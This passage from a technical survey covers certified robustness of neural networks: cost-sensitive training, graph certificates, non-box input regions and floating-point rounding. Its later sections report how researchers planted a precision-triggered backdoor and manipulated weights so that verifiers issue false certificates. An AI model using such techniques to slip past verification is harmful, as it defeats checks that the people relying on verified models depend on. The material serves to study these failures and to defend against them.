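They compared this with training on the robust loss alone, using ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of relevant test images that had no certificate against the changes that matter.

| Data set | Changes that matter | Robust loss | Cost-sensitive loss |
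|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST | any other digit to 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST | even digit to any other | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | dog to any other | 57.20% | 28.90% |

The gains tend to be largest when few misclassifications matter. Test error stayed about the same on MNIST and fell on CIFAR-10. The comparison somewhat favours the new loss, because it includes the ordinary loss with a weight tuned for each task, while the baseline has neither. The resulting certificates are also narrower, since proving that an adversary can't turn a particular 4 into a 9 doesn't rule out turning it into a 7.

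### Certificates for graphs

Graph convolutional networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Each paper might have thousands of binary attributes that record which words it contains. An ℓ∞ ball is useless for these attributes because it contains no valid input other than the original when ε < 1, and every valid input when ε = 1.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, instead let the adversary flip up to q attributes at each node and up to Q in total. The adversary may also alter a node's neighbours, because the network mixes information along the edges. If Z_i has one row per node, a layer and its counterpart in the dual network are

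```
Ẑ_{i+1} = A_i Z_i W_i + b_i          ν̂_i = A_iᵀ ν_{i+1} W_iᵀ,
```

where the matrix A_i describes which nodes influence each other. The ReLU steps are the same as before.

The penalty ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ becomes a sum over the most damaging flips. Flipping an attribute from 0 to 1 lowers the linear bound by its entry in ν̂_1 if that entry is positive, and flipping one from 1 to 0 lowers it by the entry's absolute value if the entry is negative. The method keeps the q largest reductions at each node, then adds up the Q largest of those it kept. For example, if the possible reductions are 5, 4 and 1 at one node and 3 and 2 at another, with q = 1 and Q = 2, the penalty is 5 + 3 = 8. Without the limit per node, it would be 5 + 4 = 9.

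Zügner and Günnemann's linear program also allows fractional attributes. For fixed slopes α this doesn't loosen the bound, because some worst input flips only whole attributes. The linear program itself does not always have an optimal solution with binary attributes, although Zügner and Günnemann state that it does. A counterexample is the two-unit network with margin m + z_a − z_b, where an isolated node has one attribute X and both units receive s = 2X − 1. At X = 0 and X = 1 the triangles have zero height, so the margin is m. At X = 1/2 the linear program allows a margin of m − 1/2. The certificates are still valid, since fractional attributes only enlarge the input set, but they can be looser than the theorem implies.

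The selected flips also give an attack to try on the real network. If it succeeds, the node is provably not robust. For normally trained networks, at most 30% of the nodes had neither a certificate nor a successful attack. Using the fixed slope instead of optimising α reduced the largest Q the method could certify by only 0.2 to 2.3 flips on average.

With Q = 12, robust training raised the share of nodes with a certificate from 17% to 76% on the citation network Citeseer, from 54% to 91% on Cora-ML and from 15% to 63% on PubMed. Accuracy on the unlabelled nodes did not fall. Part of this success comes from including the unlabelled nodes in the robust loss, with a smaller margin, which trains the network to keep its own predictions stable on them.

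These certificates don't cover added or removed edges. Such changes alter A_i, so the layer would multiply two unknowns and no longer be linear. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) certifies against these changes with a different method, based on PageRank and Markov decision processes.

### Regions that are not boxes

In control problems, the inputs of interest often form a region with slanted sides or holes. If the region is a union of polytopes, its support function is the maximum of the polytopes' support functions, each of which can be evaluated with one small linear program. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses this to evaluate CROWN-type linear bounds. It still computes the bound's coefficients over a box around the region, but maximises the finished bound over the region itself.

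One of their examples is a spacecraft approaching a dock. Its allowed positions form an octagon with the dock cut out, and they split this region into four convex pieces. To show that the spacecraft obeys a speed limit, they must prove that a certain function is negative. For one of the diagonal limits, the upper bound on this function was +23.1 over the enclosing box, reached at a corner outside the region, and −0.82 over the region itself.

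This gain comes from the slanted sides, not the hole. Cutting a hole out of the middle doesn't change the region's convex hull, so at first the maximum of a linear bound stays the same. The hole starts to help once branch and bound has split the box into parts that the hole cuts into. On the hardest region, the method needed 47 times fewer branches.

### Training for a tight relaxation

Certified training tightens the linear relaxation near the training images as a by-product, whereas Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, trains for tightness directly. Engineers often train a network to approximate a complicated function, then use a mixed-integer solver to find the input with the best output. As in exact verification, unstable units and a loose linear relaxation lengthen the solver's search.

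Tsay therefore adds training-loss penalties for wide activation bounds, unstable units and the gap between the network's output at a training point and the linear program's bound there. The bounds must hold over the function's whole domain, not just in small balls, and there is no class margin to protect. The gradient of the gap comes from the optimal dual variables, so the gap penalty requires solving the linear programs that the dual network was designed to avoid. The penalties reduced solving times by up to four orders of magnitude, and the networks remained competitive in accuracy.

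### Wrong labels and other changes

A predicted label can have a certificate and still be wrong. On the Cora-ML graph, the robustly trained network labels about 85% of all nodes correctly, but 91% have a certificate, so at least 5% of the nodes have a certificate for a wrong label.

A certificate also covers only the stated input set. For an MNIST digit at ε = 0.1, that set does not include the same digit moved one pixel to the side, because the move can change a pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white. Zhang and Evans note that distances like the ℓ∞ norm measure visual similarity poorly, and that small geometric changes can also produce adversarial examples.

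### How rounding breaks a proof

The bounds so far assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The same network can produce slightly different outputs on hardware that adds terms in a different order. If the smallest margin in the ball is below these differences, the running network can misclassify an input even though the proof is correct for real numbers. Rounding inside the verifier can also turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one.

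Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced such failures deliberately. They took 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and darkened them until Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier could only just prove robustness. They then found a point in the ball where the margin was almost zero and added random noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel. They attacked each image under five implementations of the convolution layers, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. Half of the 64 attacks on Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, succeeded.

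A loose bound offers some accidental protection against rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bound is too low to certify images so close to the limit. But when every unit is stable, linear bounds are exact and leave no margin for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard built a network of this kind that CROWN wrongly certified, and they found adversarial examples for all five implementations.

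In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a looser method, which bounds how fast the margin can change anywhere. The certifier was formally verified and used exact fractions, so only rounding in the network could cause errors. On three ordinary networks, a search found no false certificates for test images at the usual radii. False certificates did exist at radii of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

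An adversary who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to every unit in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding partly erases the small differences between images. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 test images, and the search found adversarial examples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

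In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a backdoor in one of Wong and Kolter's released MNIST networks. They added a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and switches the network's answers depending on the result. One version had a test accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version responded to the order of additions, and its accuracy on the same graphics card was 98.11% with images in batches of ten and 0.11% with one image at a time. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tested missed the precision-triggered backdoor on at least some images. These included DeepZ and DeepPoly, which allow for rounding but assume a particular precision and order of operations.

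These results suggest that false certificates are rare at ordinary radii for networks that users train themselves. But they are a serious problem for anyone who accepts a network from an untrusted source because a verifier approved it.

### Remedies

One precaution is to require a margin above a small threshold, or to verify a slightly larger ball than necessary. This gives a guarantee only if rounding errors provably stay below the threshold everywhere in the ball. Jia and Rinard point out that an adversary can defeat a fixed threshold by scaling the network's outputs. Murray derives a valid threshold for each network from its weights and number format, and tightens it by comparing the network's 32-bit outputs with those from a 64-bit run.

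Directed rounding instead rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. It also covers the network's own rounding errors if the analysis follows the network's precision and order of operations. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, works this way. The table gives the share of test images that are correctly classified and certified. The two methods use different input balls, so the fair comparison is between real and 32-bit arithmetic within each method.

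| Data set | Murray, real | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |

GPUPoly loses so many certificates because it adds an allowance for rounding at every product, and these allowances grow through the layers. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither method lost any, but that helps only if the deployed network also runs in 64 bits. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and most other current verifiers still assume real arithmetic.

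One can also translate the network into C and analyse the program with general software verifiers, which model floating-point operations bit by bit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 problems. Without added models of the mathematical library functions, ESBMC solved 162 correctly and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 correctly and got 121 wrong.

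Networks that use only integers or fixed-point numbers avoid much of the difficulty. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, so the verifier and the deployed network can agree exactly. Jia and Rinard recommend these networks, though they note that researchers have studied robust training much less for them than for real-valued networks.
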